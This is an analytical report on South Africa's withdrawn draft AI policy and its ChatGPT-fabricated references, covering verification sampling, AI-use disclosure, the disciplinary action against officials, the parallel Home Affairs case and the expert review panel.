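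Johan Fourie, the economic historian who helped News24, had a different objection: he expected the error to make people doubt the whole document. His concern applies whatever the references were meant to support, because if nobody opened the sources, readers have to wonder what else nobody checked. This is a good reason to examine the rest of the policy, but it does not prove that the proposals are bad. Human oversight of important decisions, for instance, can be defended on plenty of other evidence. The department has in effect accepted that the rest needs examining, since Mzekandaba reports that it asked its expert panel to assess the policy positions and the evidence for them as well as to replace the citations.

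### How many references someone would have had to check

Malatsi's phrase about not verifying "each reference" could suggest that only a complete check would have helped. A small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose that exactly 6 of the 67 entries are false, which is News24's minimum, and that a reviewer picks *n* entries at random and looks each of them up. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. There are C(67, *n*) possible samples. Since 61 entries are not false, C(61, *n*) of those samples contain no false entry. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

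1 − C(61, *n*) / C(67, *n*).

A random sample of five entries has about a 38 per cent chance of including at least one false entry, because 5,949,147 of the 9,657,648 possible samples contain none.

A sensible reviewer would have a better chance of finding a false entry by skipping the 28 submissions on the 2024 framework, which the department had received itself. That leaves 39 entries for published works, including all 6 false ones, so the chance of finding at least one false entry in a random sample of *n* is 1 − C(33, *n*) / C(39, *n*).

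| Entries checked at random | Chance of finding a false one, whole list of 67 | Chance of finding a false one, 39 published works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 59% |
| 10 | 64% | 85% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The figures apply if the reviewer recognises a false entry when looking it up. This is realistic for an article missing from the journal issue named in the entry, but less so for an obscure report. If more than six entries are false, the chances of finding one are higher. A sample would usually miss some of the false entries, but one invented article would have been reason enough to stop the draft and check the rest. Only a check of all 67 entries could guarantee that none remained.

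The reviewer could also have started with the entries that were hardest to trace. Fifteen of the 39 published works have neither a web link nor a DOI, and these include all five of the false articles that News24 printed. Checking five of the 15 at random would have given the reviewer about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of these false articles.

If someone in the minister's office had looked up twenty entries chosen at random from the whole list, the chance of finding nothing wrong would have been only about 11 per cent. Even a serious partial check would therefore probably have found a problem, which makes the September remark that nobody interrogated the bibliography the more likely explanation.

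Checking all 39 published works would have taken a little over three hours at five minutes each, a rough but reasonable guess for searching a title and looking at a journal's contents page. Even without a random sample, a reviewer who worked down the alphabetical list and looked up only the published works, skipping the first entry because it is a submission, would have reached the article in the untraceable *AI Policy Journal* on the third attempt.

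## Disclosure of AI use

Malatsi said the bibliography went unread because nobody had warned his office about AI use or unverified references. According to Moonstone, he suggested that this omission, rather than the use of AI, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. A month earlier, in the withdrawal statement carried by SAnews, he had blamed a lack of proper verification. The later explanation shifts the blame to the drafters, since only they could have disclosed their use of ChatGPT, while anyone who received the document could have verified the references.

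### The argument from non-disclosure

Nobody at the hearing set the argument out in full. Pieced together from the press accounts, it runs as follows:

1. Using an AI tool to prepare an official document is not misconduct.
2. The two suspended officials used one and did not declare it.
3. If they had declared it, reviewers would have checked the references and found the false ones.
4. Their silence therefore turned a drafting error into a failure of credibility.

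The conclusion depends on the third premise, yet none of the accounts reports anyone stating it.

Few disputed the first premise. ITWeb reports that Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe Party, called AI pervasive and unavoidable and saw nothing wrong in principle with relying on it. Malatsi and the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, both said the department was not treating AI use as misconduct. Any fault must therefore lie in hiding the use or failing to check the output.

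The officials have admitted the facts in the second premise, but it is unclear whether any rule obliged them to declare what they were doing. TechCentral reported that Malatsi told MPs on 12 May "we will be enforcing an internal responsible AI use policy", which suggests that the department was not enforcing one when the officials wrote the draft. Jordan-Dyani said the national policy was meant to provide the framework for many such questions. If the officials knew that ChatGPT had supplied the references, keeping quiet was a lapse of candour whatever the rules were, but it is harder to call it a breach without a rule to point to.

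Little evidence supports the third premise. A declaration might have made reviewers suspicious, but by Malatsi's own account the department had no verification system they could have used to act on the warning.

Much also depends on what the officials would have declared. They later acknowledged using ChatGPT for editing. If a cover note had said that, a busy reader would probably have thought of grammar and moved on. In the Reuters report carried by TechCentral, however, Malatsi refers to undisclosed AI use in compiling the references, and a note saying so would have led most reviewers to check them immediately. The premise is plausible if the minister's description is accurate, but weak if the director-general's is.

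A declaration would also have to accompany every new version to be of much use. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who teaches at Stellenbosch University, guessed in Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot* that somebody had tried to finish the document, put it through a language model and not checked the result. If he is right, that person may have used ChatGPT after the impact assessors and the other departments had cleared an earlier version, when there was nothing to declare.

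Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion gives too much weight to the lack of disclosure. If the officials had declared that they used ChatGPT and the reviewers had still approved the reference list, the Gazette would have printed the same false entries, News24 would have found them, and the department would have had to explain why it ignored a warning.

Malatsi came close to conceding this when Nchabeleng asked what guidelines the department had for using AI. The minister said that people who use AI must disclose it, and that because some of them will fail to do so, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", the department must have internal guardrails that work without disclosure. This is a sensible principle, but he did not say what the guidelines were. The principle also weakens the argument from non-disclosure, because if a department should be able to catch false references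 when nobody declares AI use, the officials' silence cannot excuse its failure to catch these.

### Disclosure, verification and detection

The systems that Malatsi said the department lacked would have to cover more than one kind of check. Disclosure means that the drafter states whether they used an AI tool, and for what. Verification means checking that a cited work exists and supports the claim it is cited for. Detection means trying to tell from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. A document can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. For example, an official might honestly declare AI use but leave a false reference in place, and a text written entirely by ChatGPT could have a flawless bibliography.

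In its response to the withdrawal, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) asked for appropriate disclosure of AI use in policy development and, under a separate heading, for strong standards of evidence quality, traceability and verification. It also asked policymakers to document their methods and sources of information, a requirement that would apply whether or not they had used AI.

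The table compares what each check would reveal in four cases. In the first, disclosure works as the department hopes. The others are harder.

| Case | A declaration of AI use | Looking up the references | An AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official asks ChatGPT for sources | Gives a clear reason to check the list | Exposes the invented entries | Says little, because a reference is short and formulaic |
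| An official uses ChatGPT only to improve the language | Suggests that the prose needs a second look | Exposes any entry that the tool changed or added | May flag the prose but says nothing about the sources |
| An official translates a foreign text by machine | Gives a reason to compare the translation with the original | Exposes entries that do not exist, but not whether the translation caused the fault | May flag the translation even if a person wrote the original |
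| An official copies a false reference from a foreign document in good faith | Reveals nothing, because the official used no AI | Exposes the entry | Says little, for the same reason as in the first case |

Officials are most likely to think they have nothing to declare when they use AI for language editing, and some governments would agree. Internal guidance from Australia's Department of Finance, released under freedom of information law, exempts routine drafting and summarising from disclosure if a staff member reviews and approves the final content. It also exempts text clearly marked as a draft that will be substantively edited. But staff must disclose AI-generated content that significantly influences decisions, including policy decisions, or that no subject-matter expert has reviewed.

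Under these rules, the South African officials could have claimed an exemption, since their department called the text a work in progress and published it for comment. They would also have had to disclose AI use if AI-generated material had significantly influenced the policy. The guidance does not specify which list prevails when a document falls under both. Its exemption for routine drafting is reasonable only because someone reviews the result, and that review failed in Pretoria.

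People who use machine translation may not recognise that they are using AI. An official who pastes a Spanish text into a translation website may think of the site as a dictionary. Jordan-Dyani said that officials had translated the Chilean document, but the accounts of the hearing do not describe how. A disclosure rule would have to name translation tools, or some people would leave them out without meaning to deceive anyone.

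The copied reference weakens the department's argument most. Suppose a foreign author used a chatbot that invented an article, and a South African official later copied the reference, believing it was real. The official could truthfully declare that no AI had been used for the references. Only the foreign author could have disclosed the chatbot's role.

Jordan-Dyani came close to describing such a case when she traced the references to the Chilean document. If they were already in it, disclosure by her own staff would not have revealed their origin, although a declaration about ChatGPT might by chance have prompted someone to check the list. Tracing the references to the Chilean document therefore weakens non-disclosure as an explanation.

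The drafters could instead have declared where they found each reference, as ASSAf's request for documented sources implies. A reviewer would then have seen that a group of entries came second-hand from a foreign text, which is a good reason to look them up whether or not AI was used.

### How often people disclose, and how well detectors work

People do not always follow disclosure rules. The best evidence comes from academic publishing, where many journals have required authors to declare AI use for several years. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, found that about 70 per cent of the journals studied had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. The use of AI writing tools grew about as fast in those journals as in the rest. In a sample of some 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76,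 or about one in a thousand, explicitly disclosed AI use. Some of the other papers were written without AI, but far too few to explain such a low rate of disclosure.

*Nature* reported in 2025 that fewer than a quarter of authors submitting to the American Association for Cancer Research's journals had disclosed AI use, although the journals required it. Offices seem to have the same problem. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 per cent of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own work.

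Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025) and found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not, but that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. The second finding gives some support to Malatsi's claim that non-disclosure harmed the policy's credibility, but the first means that a drafter who expects nobody to check has an incentive to say nothing.

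A simple calculation shows how much a department loses by waiting for declarations. Let *d* be the chance that a drafter who used AI declares it, *c* the chance that a reviewer who sees the declaration checks the references, and *f* the chance that the check finds a false one. If reviewers check only after a declaration, the chance of catching the problem is

*d* × *c* × *f*.

If *d* is one in four, roughly the cancer journals' upper limit, and every declaration leads to a complete and successful check (so *c* and *f* are both 1), the department would catch only 25 per cent of such documents. Without any declaration, looking up ten randomly chosen published works from the South African list would have had about an 85 per cent chance of finding a false entry. Civil servants may be more forthcoming than cancer researchers, but they would have to declare AI use at least 85 per cent of the time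 for checks prompted by declarations to match that.

Detectors do not rely on writers to be honest about using AI, and the best of them have improved a great deal. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy; by the company's figures, it had identified only 26 per cent of AI-written texts. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged many human texts.

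The choice of product therefore matters, especially in South Africa, where most people's first language is not English. But even a perfect detector could not check a bibliography, because it could not establish whether the *AI Policy Journal* exists. It could only show a supervisor that a machine had probably written a chapter, which the department does not regard as misconduct. At most, a positive result would be a reason to check the references, which the department could do without a detector.

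### The department's responsible AI use policy

The department's remedy is an internal policy on responsible AI use, meant to settle when officials may use the technology. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the policy should require disclosure, include processes for validating AI output and make people more clearly accountable for any output they put into official work. According to Moonstone, she also wanted stronger verification and authentication in addition to self-disclosure.

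Accounts of the hearing disagree about how far the department had got with its framework. Moonstone reports that the department had begun developing it. Mzekandaba reports that Jordan-Dyani said the department was already enforcing it and had taken it through its governance structures. The Citizen also describes the policy as imposed. The department may have approved a first version for its own staff while continuing to develop it, or the reporters may have understood the same remarks differently.

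The work with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, is at an earlier stage. Jordan-Dyani described it as a broader approach that could support training and guidance across government. The accounts give no date for it and no indication that it binds other departments yet.

Searches in early December 2026 found no published text of the internal policy and no report on its status since the hearing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers translation, whether an official who only edits with ChatGPT must say so, or whether anyone has to look up references when nobody has declared AI use. The last question matters most because Malatsi told Nchabeleng that the guardrails must work in that situation.

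The Australian guidance requires staff to complete a course on AI basics before using the tools, and to register uses that involve personal, protected or classified information if no approval already exists. A governance committee oversees AI use in the department. The guidance also tells staff to verify AI output, but it does not assign anyone to check the references in a policy document. If the South African policy has the same gap, another false bibliography could get through even if disclosure improves.

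### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

TechCentral's *The AI policy that AI broke* pointed out that the South African draft was not the first blunder of its kind. In a similar case in Australia in 2025, the organisation responsible eventually declared its use of AI.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* published Rudge's findings in August.

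Deloitte corrected the report, and the department put the new version online in early October. The corrected version had 127 references instead of 141 and no longer contained the invented quotation. In a new passage on methodology, Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The department had licensed the tools and hosted them on its own cloud service. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee but did not say that AI had caused the false references.

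The declaration came after the errors were known, so the case cannot show directly whether an earlier one would have prevented them, but it does give some reason for doubt. Because the department hosted the tools, at least some of its staff presumably knew that Deloitte was using AI, and the department still published the false references. Those staff may have believed that the firm was using AI only for technical analysis. If so, they would have had no particular reason to check the bibliography, and neither would a South African reviewer who heard that ChatGPT had helped with editing.

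The Australian department said that the substance of the review stood and that the recommendations had not changed, much as the South African department first told News24 that the errors did not affect the substance of its draft. But Rudge told the *Guardian* that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. His objection would apply to the South African redraft if officials kept a claim and then looked for literature to support it. Declaring the use of AI would not resolve this, because a reader would still need to know whether the evidence came before the claim.

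## Who was held responsible

In its argument about disclosure, the department blames the people who used ChatGPT without saying so, and it began its disciplinary action with them. On 30 April 2026, four days after Malatsi withdrew the draft, director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani announced that the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension. The department has not named them. No other official or politician is known to have faced formal action over the policy since then.

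### Suspension and the 60-day limit

The consequence management that Malatsi had promised starts with an investigation, which may lead to charges and a disciplinary hearing. Chapter 7 of the *SMS Handbook* (2003), the rulebook of the Senior Management Service, sets out the procedure for senior managers (directors and above). Most other staff in government departments fall under a code agreed between the state and the public-service unions, which the South African Government's *Public Service Handbook* (2024) lists as Resolution 1 of 2003. The department has not disclosed the two officials' ranks, so outsiders cannot tell which rules apply.

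A department can suspend an official before any hearing if the alleged misconduct is serious and the official's presence at work might interfere with the investigation. The official stays on full pay. When the president suspended the director-general of the Public Service Commission under chapter 7 in 2020, the Presidency (2020) said the suspension was not a judgment. Jordan-Dyani gave MPs the same assurance about her two officials.

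Once a department has suspended someone, it has up to 60 days to hold a disciplinary hearing, and the chairperson of the hearing decides whether to allow a postponement. The police have a similar rule under the *South African Police Service Act, 1995*, which specifies calendar days and has the chairperson rule on the suspension when they run out. The Department of Public Service and Administration, which oversees employment rules across government, described the limit more strictly in its *Report regarding suspensions on full pay within the Public Service* (2012), as 60 days to finalise the whole case, or 90 if the official appeals. Under either reading, the limit does not require a department to publish its findings or to investigate people it has not suspended.

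Jordan-Dyani seems to have meant the stricter reading. According to Moonstone, she told the committee that the investigation was in its final stages and that the department intended to finish the process within 60 days. It had appointed an investigating officer and disciplinary chairpersons, and she expected hearings to begin within weeks. The press accounts do not make clear when the 60 days began. In calendar days, the period ended on 29 June if it began with the suspensions, or on 25 July if it began with the meeting with MPs.

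She also promised the committee an update once the processes were over. News searches in early December 2026 found no report of a disciplinary hearing, a finding or a penalty. By 5 December, 219 days had passed since the suspensions. The two officials may still be suspended on full pay, or they may have returned to work or left the public service.

A long delay would not be unusual. The DPSA's *Public Service and Administration clarifies reported suspension costs* reported that 674 officials were on precautionary suspension or transfer at the end of December 2025, and that 516 of them, about 77 per cent, had passed 90 days. This figure probably exaggerates how often cases run late, because a count on a single day is more likely to include long cases. A year-long suspension is six times as likely to be counted as a two-month one. Even so, the DPSA had found departments missing the limit as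 early as 2010, and Jordan-Dyani's timetable was optimistic by public service standards.

### The scapegoat objection

Malatsi wrote on X that he had asked the director-general to investigate and to act against anyone found responsible for wrongdoing. The department had not yet suspended anyone when Khusela Sangoni Diko, the committee's chairperson, replied that Malatsi was looking for a scapegoat, or a "scape-bot". The pun refers to shifting blame onto a subordinate and onto the software. TechCentral reported that Phumzile van Damme, the former DA shadow minister, similarly rejected blaming a junior official, on the grounds that the department and the ministry had both failed in their due diligence.

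Some MPs at the hearing worried, ITWeb reported, that the two officials might be scapegoats for the department's own lack of oversight. Others asked how only two people could be responsible when the document had gone through so many stages of review.

The objection holds even if the two officials deserve a penalty. The references reached the Gazette because somebody put them in the draft and everyone who handled it afterwards let them through. Disciplining only the drafters would address the first failure but not the second, and the drafters could be taking blame that belongs to others.

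The department's account of the offence makes it harder to justify treating the drafters differently from those who approved their work. It told MPs that its concern was undisclosed AI use combined with a failure to verify the sources. Only the people who used ChatGPT could have failed to disclose it, but anyone whose job included quality assurance could be charged with failing to verify the sources. Whether an employer applies its rules consistently matters under South African labour law, so a suspended official could reasonably ask why the same lapse is misconduct for a drafter but an "oversight" for those who approved the work.

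The department could answer that the drafters knew, or should have known, where the entries came from, while the reviewers had no warning. That is a good reason to penalize the drafters more heavily, but it excuses the reviewers completely only if checking references was not part of their job. If nobody had that task, disciplining a reviewer for neglecting it would be unfair, and the fault would lie with whoever was responsible for the procedure.

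Jordan-Dyani denied that the department was looking for scapegoats. "We do not want to make it a punitive process," she told the committee, adding that the aim was to instil accountability. Her denial addressed the department's motives, but the MPs were worried that two officials could end up bearing all the consequences, which could happen without anybody planning it. Her description of the process is also hard to reconcile with the fact that it can end in dismissal, and with the message, reported by The Citizen, that consequence management was non-negotiable.

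*Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026) quotes her statement of 30 April, in which she said that "the irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the document's integrity and that the matter was still under investigation. The department had therefore told the public what went wrong before its investigator had finished, and its explanation focused on the people who used the tools rather than those who approved the result.

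In his reply, Malatsi conceded to MPs that an honest reflection would reveal "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". If he is right, disciplinary hearings can address only part of the failure, because they decide charges against individuals and cannot repair an approval process. But people run systems too, and a department lacks a step for checking references because nobody in charge introduced one. The minister's concession therefore shifts the question of responsibility to the department's leadership.

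The investigation may cover more people than the department suspended. A department suspends people to protect an investigation, and it may see no risk in leaving a careless reviewer at work. iAfrica reported that the investigation would also cover why nobody identified the references earlier. If it did, the department could still charge reviewers or change their duties. No report of either had appeared by December.

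### Drafter, director-general, minister and Cabinet

The dispute was partly about facts and partly about two kinds of responsibility. Officials answer to their employer for what they did or failed to do, while a minister answers to Parliament for the whole department, including things the minister did not know about.

Section 92 of the Constitution sets out the second kind. Ministers are responsible for the powers and functions that the president assigns to them, and members of Cabinet are accountable to Parliament both individually and collectively. They must also give Parliament full and regular reports on matters under their control. (The *Public Service Regulations, 2016* (2016) happen to contain a regulation 92 as well, which allows the public service minister to set misconduct procedures for senior managers. It has nothing to do with the accountability of politicians.)

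The drafters bear the narrowest responsibility. They answer for how they compiled the references and what they told their superiors, but they did not decide to send the policy to Cabinet or publish it.

The director-general, Jordan-Dyani, is in a more awkward position. Heads of department are responsible for staff discipline, as the DPSA points out, so it was normal for Malatsi to instruct Jordan-Dyani to run the investigation. But a director-general also answers for the department's internal checks, and those checks had failed. It is unclear whether Jordan-Dyani or the acting director-general approved the text, but either way, an investigation under the director-general's authority would have to examine a decision made in the director-general's own office.

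The rules allow directors-general to be disciplined, but someone more senior has to start the process. In the 2020 case, the president had given the minister for the public service the power to investigate. Nobody has reported a similar step at the communications department, and nothing made public shows misconduct by either director-general. The only problem is that the person in charge of the inquiry had an interest in its findings.

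Malatsi accepted responsibility in general terms. Mzekandaba reports that Malatsi and the department took full responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight", and at the hearing he admitted a lapse of his own. Under section 92 he had to answer for the draft whether or not he had read the bibliography, so Diko was right that he could not discharge his responsibility by finding a guilty official.

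But the "scape-bot" charge was premature as an accusation about the minister's conduct. Any minister who learns of false references has to ask someone to find out how they got there, and he had done little more than that when Diko posted. A month later, after members of her committee pressed him repeatedly, he accepted that the fault went beyond individuals. Because he conceded this under questioning, it reveals little about his motives in April, but he did not leave all the blame with his staff. iAfrica reported that he also declined to tell the broadcaster SABC whether anyone would lose their job, because he did not want to influence the investigation.

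The consequences were still very uneven. The officials had to leave their workplace within days, while Malatsi was still speaking publicly as minister in September. This difference follows from the Constitution, which does not provide for the precautionary suspension of ministers. The president can dismiss a minister, and a majority of the National Assembly can force the president to reconstitute the Cabinet by passing a motion of no confidence in it. A portfolio committee can demand explanations but has neither of these powers. The ANC Parliamentary Caucus promised to hold Malatsi accountable "through every mechanism available to this Parliament". Malatsi himself had offered "a transparent explanation of the outcomes of this investigation" in his letter to Diko, quoted by Moyo, but none was public by early December.

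Cabinet shares responsibility collectively. President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's ministers had also approved the draft, a fact the ANC's statement left out. If approving a document with false references shows a failure of diligence, as the study group wrote of Malatsi, then members of its own party failed too. That is a double standard, but it does little to excuse Malatsi. Other ministers could expect him to have had his department's evidence checked before he brought it to them, and trusting a colleague's paperwork is less serious than submitting it. Collective accountability also does not cancel individual accountability, since section 92 imposes both.

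Cabinet's reliance on the sponsoring minister was a problem beyond AI policy too. On 3 April, nine days after first approving Malatsi's draft, Cabinet approved an immigration policy with a far worse reference list.

### The Home Affairs white paper

The second document was the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. The home affairs minister, Leon Schreiber, who also belongs to the DA, had promoted it as the most fundamental reform in its field for a generation. A white paper sets out settled government policy, whereas Malatsi's draft was still open for comment.

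*Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (Mokwena, 2026) reports that News24 could not verify or trace 102 of the white paper's 148 references. Some titles were fictitious. Other entries gave details that nobody could use to find the document, or listed the wrong authors and dates for real works. Because the 102 include these misdescribed works, iAfrica overstated the problem when it called more than 100 of the references fabricated.

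On 30 April, the day Jordan-Dyani announced her department's suspensions, Home Affairs announced its own. The department reported in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that it had suspended a chief director that afternoon and would suspend a director involved in the drafting the following Monday. It withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper. It also appointed two law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022.

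| | Draft AI policy | Immigration white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approval | 25 March, for public comment | 3 April |
| Entries in the reference list | 67 | 148 |
| Faulty entries, by News24's count | At least 6 (9%) | 102 (69%) |
| What the department withdrew | The whole draft | The reference list |
| Officials suspended | Two, ranks not disclosed | A chief director and a director |
| Who handles the case | The department, under its director-general | A law firm manages the disciplinary process |
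| Review of older policy documents | None reported | A second law firm, back to 30 November 2022 |

The cut-off date is the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Home Affairs wrongly called this the first public release of a large language model, since people could already download or use earlier models. The date still makes sense as a practical starting point, because few officials would have used such a model before then. The review covers about three years and five months of policy work.

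Home Affairs defended keeping the white paper by saying that someone had generated the references and attached them after the text was finished. The body does not cite them, and the department argued that it still accurately reflected the government's position, developed through consultation across departments and with the public. A white paper can accurately state a government's position without a reference list, but readers then have less information to judge whether the position rests on good evidence. The department's explanation also means that the references cannot have informed the policy and could only make it look better researched than it was.

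Malatsi could have tried a similar defence, since none of the false entries News24 printed supported a footnote in the AI draft. At the hearing he also spoke of a "maximum of six" hallucinated references, although News24 had found at least six. Yet he withdrew the whole draft, while the department with a much larger problem kept its policy. This is partly because withdrawing a consultation draft causes delay, while withdrawing a white paper reopens decisions that the government regards as settled. Careless use of AI was also harder to defend in an AI policy than in an immigration policy.

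Home Affairs was more open about whom it had suspended. It withheld the names but gave the ranks, which showed that those suspended were not all junior staff. A chief director is normally two grades below a director-general. The communications department could also have given ranks without identifying anyone, at least if several of its officials held the same rank. That would have answered or confirmed part of Van Damme's objection.

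Neither department has published the result of its case. On 30 November, SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) reported that four officials had been dismissed after appeals and five others had received written warnings, two of them with salary suspensions. Home Affairs described the dismissals as part of a campaign against corruption and misconduct in which 102 officials had lost their jobs (the match with the number of faulty references is a coincidence). The announcement does not connect any of the nine officials with the white paper.

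### Internal and outside inquiries

Home Affairs' use of law firms looks more credible than an investigation run by the director-general, because an outside lawyer has no career in the department to protect and did not approve the document. But the firms' independence is limited, since the department chose them, pays them and defines what they examine. It is unclear from accounts of the hearing whether the investigating officer or the chairpersons in the communications department's process came from outside, so that process may be less internal than it sounds.

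The more important difference is how senior a person an inquiry can hold responsible. Jordan-Dyani was investigating on the instructions of the minister, whose office had handled the draft and had not checked the references. She could describe what his office received, but it would be very unusual for a director-general to find her own minister negligent. The Home Affairs firms do not obviously solve this problem, because one handles discipline, which does not apply to ministers, and the other reviews documents.

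An earlier case at the Department of Health, over a communications contract with a company called Digital Vibes, shows what a more independent inquiry can do. An independent forensic audit firm and the Special Investigating Unit, a state body that investigates corruption and maladministration, examined the contract. The unit recommended that the president act against the health minister, Zweli Mkhize, who resigned. The unit also implicated three senior officials. The department had the State Attorney appoint an independent senior counsel to preside over their disciplinary hearing, and it published the outcome in *Health announces disciplinary hearing outcomes*.

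According to DispatchLIVE (2022), the three officials faced ten charges between them, and the hearing found them guilty on four, with each guilty on at least one. Most of the charges failed, which supports Jordan-Dyani's warning against treating a suspension as proof of guilt. The department had suspended the officials in 2021, but the independent process did not produce results until July 2022.

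The Digital Vibes case concerned public money, and sending a corruption unit after six false references would be excessive. But the communications department could, with little effort, have dealt with the officials' conduct through the normal disciplinary process and separately asked someone from outside, such as a retired auditor or a senior official of another department, to find out which reviewers had received the reference list and what each was supposed to check. That person would have needed the dated drafts and the approval records, but no power to punish anyone.

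Publishing the findings matters at least as much as the independence of the investigation. If the communications department released its findings on the approval stages, with the officials' names removed, MPs could compare them with the records and judge whether more senior people should also have been blamed. They could not do this with an unpublished outside report.

The communications department does not appear to have assigned anyone to check its other documents for undeclared use of ChatGPT, the task given to the second Home Affairs law firm. Such use may have affected documents other than the AI policy, and discipline over one draft will not reveal them. Daily Investor's *DA push for tech in government comes back to bite* reported that, after the Home Affairs suspensions, Schreiber promised that DA ministers would have their departments "urgently implement AI verification" when approving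 policies. That commitment covers Malatsi's department, but only for documents it has yet to approve.

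## The expert panel and the redraft

The most important of those documents is the new version of the AI policy. Malatsi appointed the National AI Expert Review Panel, seven people from outside the department, to review it. He announced the panel on 12 May when he tabled the department's budget. At the hearing two weeks later, he and his officials explained what the panel would do, but they did not make clear who would look up the references in the next draft.

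### The members and how Malatsi chose them

Benjamin Rosman, the chair, is a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. In 2025, *Time* magazine named him one of the 100 most influential thinkers in AI, according to TechCentral. The table combines details from Mzekandaba's report of the hearing and MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026).

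| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at Wits; head of its Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery (MIND) Institute | AI research and robotics |
| Vukosi Marivate | Computer scientist at the University of Pretoria; director of its African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence | AI research |
| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa, a think tank; University of Cape Town | Digital policy |
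| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans | Competition law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | Long-term government planning |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of cyber and information security at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research organisation | Cybersecurity |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyberlaw |

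Rosman told MyBroadband that the minister had picked the members himself and personally contacted each of them. He seems to have done so quickly, as the CSIR dates Mtsweni's appointment to 1 May, five days after Malatsi withdrew the draft.

The members are unpaid. Malatsi told MPs that the department would cover only logistical costs, such as transport and perhaps a venue. Moonstone reports that the members had to submit conflict-of-interest declarations. Accounts of the hearing do not mention what the members declared or whether the department would publish the declarations.

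The declarations matter because several members have links to organisations that an AI policy would affect. According to MyBroadband, Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025. Marivate co-founded the South African company Lelapa AI, and Rosman has also been involved in it. Irvine's firm advises businesses. Such links are hard to avoid in a small field and are not evidence of bias. But Article One had already asked how far companies had shaped the first draft, and because only the department can read the declarations, the public cannot use them to answer that question about the second.

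### Five tasks

Jeanette Morwane, the acting deputy director-general, told MPs that the panel would advise the minister, not write the policy. A team in the department would redraft it, taking the panel's recommendations into account. Some reports described a larger role for the panel. ITWeb wrote on 12 May that the panel would "drive the development" of the policy, and TechCentral wrote that it would rebuild the draft. The Citizen reported Malatsi as saying that the internal team ensures Parliament keeps a prominent role in finalising the policy. This is probably a slip, since Mzekandaba and MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa's botched AI policy announced* (2026) both quote him as saying "the department", not Parliament.

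The department limited the panel to five tasks, which Mzekandaba lists. The table shows whether each task would have exposed the false references if a panel had done it before Cabinet approved the first draft.

| Task | Would it have exposed the false references? | Does it address the policy's substance? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound, its evidence adequate, and its approach in line with international practice and a framing document from the department | Probably, if members opened the sources when judging the evidence | Yes |
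| Identify sections to revise, expand or remove, with reasons | No | Yes |
| Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious citations and strengthen the evidence | Yes, because members must first find out which citations are fictitious | Only where a source supports a particular proposal |
| Give written opinions on questions from the minister | Only if the minister asked about the references | Depends on the questions |
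| Review the new draft and an accompanying discussion document, and give a final opinion on whether they reflect the panel's advice and whether material concerns remain | Not necessarily | Yes, but mainly by comparing the text with earlier advice |

Most of this work concerns substance, and it needs experts. Checking references does not, and a student assistant could have done it equally well.

Replacing the fictitious citations is also an odd task, because none of the false entries that News24 printed supported a particular sentence. The panel therefore has no claims to find better sources for. If members replaced the false entries with real articles on similar subjects, the list would be accurate, but readers still would not know what the proposals were based on. Attaching sources to the proposals themselves, which had no footnotes in the first draft, would help more. The instruction to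 strengthen the evidence for "substantive policy positions" allows this.

The largest gap is in checking references that the department adds while redrafting. The panel can vouch for the sources it recommends, but drafters may use others, which the panel will see only at the final review. An invented article would be a "material concern", but a member could miss it by comparing the new draft with the panel's recommendations without opening the sources.

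Malatsi described a broader duty when he said, according to The Citizen, that the panel would "authenticate all references". If the members check the references in the final text, they will close the gap, although their list of tasks does not require it. The department's internal AI use policy might assign the check to somebody, but its text is not public. Whoever checks the references should use the version that goes to Cabinet. The department planned the panel's final review for October and the Cabinet stages for November and December, so officials could still change the text after the panel's review.

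The panel's five tasks all concern documents. None involves examining how the department approved the first draft, so the panel cannot substitute for an outside inquiry into the failed checks.

### The MPs' objections

According to ITWeb, MPs had concerns about the panel's composition and cost, and about how the minister had selected its members. They also asked why the department had chosen a panel of six (probably not counting the chair) instead of a colloquium with many stakeholders.

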